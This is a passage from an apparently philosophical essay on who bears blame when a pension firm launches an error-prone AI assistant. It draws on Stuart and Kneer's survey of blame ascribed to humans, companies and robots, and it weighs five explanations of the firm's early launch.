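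Critics of corporate blame can also find more individuals to hold responsible than Pettit's argument suggests. Salviato, who denies in a doctoral thesis that companies have moral responsibility of their own, distinguishes individuals' direct involvement in a wrong from their structural responsibility, which is tied to the company's structure. The person who designed the pension firm's two-question form left years ago, but the present managers still use it, though they could have changed it. On a view like Salviato's, they might bear structural responsibility for what the form left out, even if they had nothing to do with this launch.

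This probably deals with many of the supposed wrongs without an author, but not with all of them. Suppose the senior managers had asked a reputable consultant to review the form and been told it was fine, and that Ana, Ben and Carla had each been told, by someone they had reason to trust, that another department was checking the answers. Everyone would then have a decent excuse, but the firm would still have sold answers without taking account of whether they were true.

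Unlike a natural disaster, a firm can consider a complaint and change what it does, so it seems right to blame it if it had a fair chance to find the gap before the launch. If even a careful review would have missed the gap, the firm has an excuse too, and we should accept that nobody is to blame. The feeling that somebody must be to blame is a weak argument against this, since people have felt the same about earthquakes.

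### Sharing the blame

We can blame a company and still blame the people who run it. Björnsson and Hess note that if one person hires another to do something wrong, we often hold both responsible, and they see no reason why the case of a company and its senior managers should be different.

The pension firm would be responsible for its procedures, its advertisement and what it did after the complaint. Its managers would be responsible for what they knew and what they deliberately avoided asking. An engineer who found that the assistant was wrong about widows' pensions and reported it clearly has done most of what we can expect of her, even if the launch went ahead. An engineer who noticed the error and said nothing has less of an excuse, though we should ask what happened to the last person who reported a problem. The laboratory that supplied the model may share the blame if it told the firm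 that the model was more reliable than the laboratory's tests showed.

Users can also be to blame. The student who hands in a chatbot's essay without caring whether it is true is a clear example, and so is a financial adviser who copies the assistant's answer into a letter to a client. The widow differs from both because she used the assistant for exactly what the firm offered it for and passed its answer on to nobody.

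List tentatively defends the view that an AI system could itself be a responsible agent under certain conditions, though having beliefs and goals is not enough. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have engineered them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. The pension firm could, for example, agree before the launch to answer for any loss the assistant causes. The widow would then know whom to ask for her money, but not whether the firm had cared, because a conscientious firm and a careless one could sign the same agreement.

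### How people assign guilt

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people ascribe guilty states of mind to AI systems and companies as readily as to humans. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and did not answer implausibly fast.

Each participant read one version of a short story in which "Jarvis" managed the fields of a potato-farming company, Shill & Co., and used a new fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee in some versions, a subcontracting company in others, and in the rest a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The story stated either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis didn't. It ended either with a dry season, in which many people became seriously ill, or with a rainy one,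 which diluted the fertilizer so much that nobody did. This made twelve versions, with about forty participants for each. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more to people's ratings than the type of agent Jarvis was. Setting the other factors aside, knowledge accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in ratings of wrongness and 22 percent of the variation in blame. The type of agent accounted for almost none of the variation in wrongness and about 4 percent of the variation in blame. People blamed the company about as much as they blamed the human being. They also ascribed broadly similar knowledge and desire to all three agents, though on average they didn't think any of them wanted the pollution.

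Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely when they said a robot knew something, so they offered participants four descriptions on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Participants did not favour the more cautious wordings for the robot or the company.

Stuart and Kneer found, unexpectedly, that participants blamed the robot less when its action made people ill than when it did no damage. They suggest that serious harm leads people to look for a human who can take responsibility, and they cite earlier work in which more blame for an AI system went with less blame for its owners, users or designers. The evidence that harm reduced blame for the robot is thin, because the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

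The result on knowledge is also less surprising than it sounds. Half the stories stated outright that Jarvis knew about the pollution, so participants who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. No one rated Shill & Co., which employed the human Jarvis, so the experiment can't show how people would divide the blame between the pension firm and its assistant.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not settle who is guilty. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, and a survey of the spectators would not have established that the pigs were murderers. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people misjudge robots because treating a machine as if it had aims helps them predict its behaviour, and this easily leads them to credit it with a mind. Velasquez could explain the ratings for companies the same way, while Pettit could say that people had noticed something true about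 companies. The study is better evidence of how the public will react. If people treat a company that knew of a risk much as they treat a person who did, a company's defence will depend heavily on what it can say about what it knew.

### One launch, five explanations

Suppose the pension firm's tests found forty false answers in a thousand, twenty-two of them to the hundred questions about widows' and widowers' pensions. The firm brought the launch forward by six weeks and advertised "expert pension answers you can rely on". Indifference is one of several things that would explain the firm's conduct.

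If the firm was indifferent, we would expect to find that it set the date and slogan before the results arrived, and that nobody who signed the release asked what the results were. Other signs of indifference in release decisions, such as turning down a cheap remedy, would also be evidence. The firm would then deserve serious blame, as would any manager who could have asked about the results and didn't bother, because people's retirement income was at stake.

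The managers may instead have been sincere but too optimistic, knowing about the forty errors but believing that an update would remove most of them before many customers had used the assistant. To test this, we could ask whether they said the same thing in private as in public, and whether they acted on it. A manager who let the assistant plan her own mother's retirement was probably sincere. Optimists should also change course if the update fails. Managers who do so may have been only negligent, which is a lesser fault than indifference. But if they explain away one bad result after another, their optimism starts to look like the insouciance that Cassam described.

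A third possibility is that the firm weighed the errors against the benefits and decided that customers would be better off with the assistant. Suppose a right answer is worth £50 to a customer on average and a wrong one costs her £1,000. A thousand answers would then bring £48,000 of benefit and £40,000 of harm, a net benefit of £8,000. But the hundred answers to bereaved customers would bring £3,900 of benefit and £22,000 of harm. If the firm had sent those customers to a human adviser, the net benefit of the assistant's other answers would have been £26,100. A firm that made this calculation would have had good reason to notice the difference. We should therefore look for a written comparison from before the launch and evidence that it affected what the firm did. A firm that weighed the errors fairly and protected bereaved customers might deserve no blame for the launch, but it would still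 be responsible for the slogan, because customers can't accept a risk that the firm has told them doesn't exist.

Perhaps a rival was about to release its own assistant and the firm feared losing customers. Emails about the rival would support this, but the best evidence would be whether the firm took precautions that wouldn't have delayed the launch. Competition can explain why the firm launched six weeks early, but it can't easily explain why the firm didn't send bereaved customers to its existing telephone staff, if it could have arranged that in an afternoon. The excuse is also stronger for a firm facing closure than for one that would have lost a small share of the market. Even so, pressure may cause indifference rather than rule it out, just as ambition can make a person callous. Some of the blame might then extend to the rival, or to a regulator that could have set the same minimum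 standard for both firms.

Finally, the knowledge may have been scattered. The testers knew about the twenty-two errors, the release committee saw only the overall figure, and the copywriter saw neither. Distribution lists for the reports would help to show this, as would the firm's behaviour once someone connected the information. If it corrected the answers within a day of the widow's complaint, its problem was probably communication. If the same thing had happened with its previous product and it had changed nothing, it evidently didn't much mind being ignorant. Individual employees would deserve little blame, but the company would deserve more for how it passes on information. Firms have a motive to offer this explanation whether or not it is true. Crofts reports that Australian banks facing a royal commission much preferred looking immoral or incompetent to looking criminal.

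These explanations can be true together, and the records may not be good enough to choose between them. A critic can still blame the firm for whatever it did wrong under every explanation that remains. Suppose the evidence rules out everything except indifference and honest over-optimism. The critic can't then say that the firm didn't care whether its answers were true. But under either explanation, the firm told customers they could rely on the answers when its own tests had found the assistant wrong about widows' pensions more than a fifth of the time.
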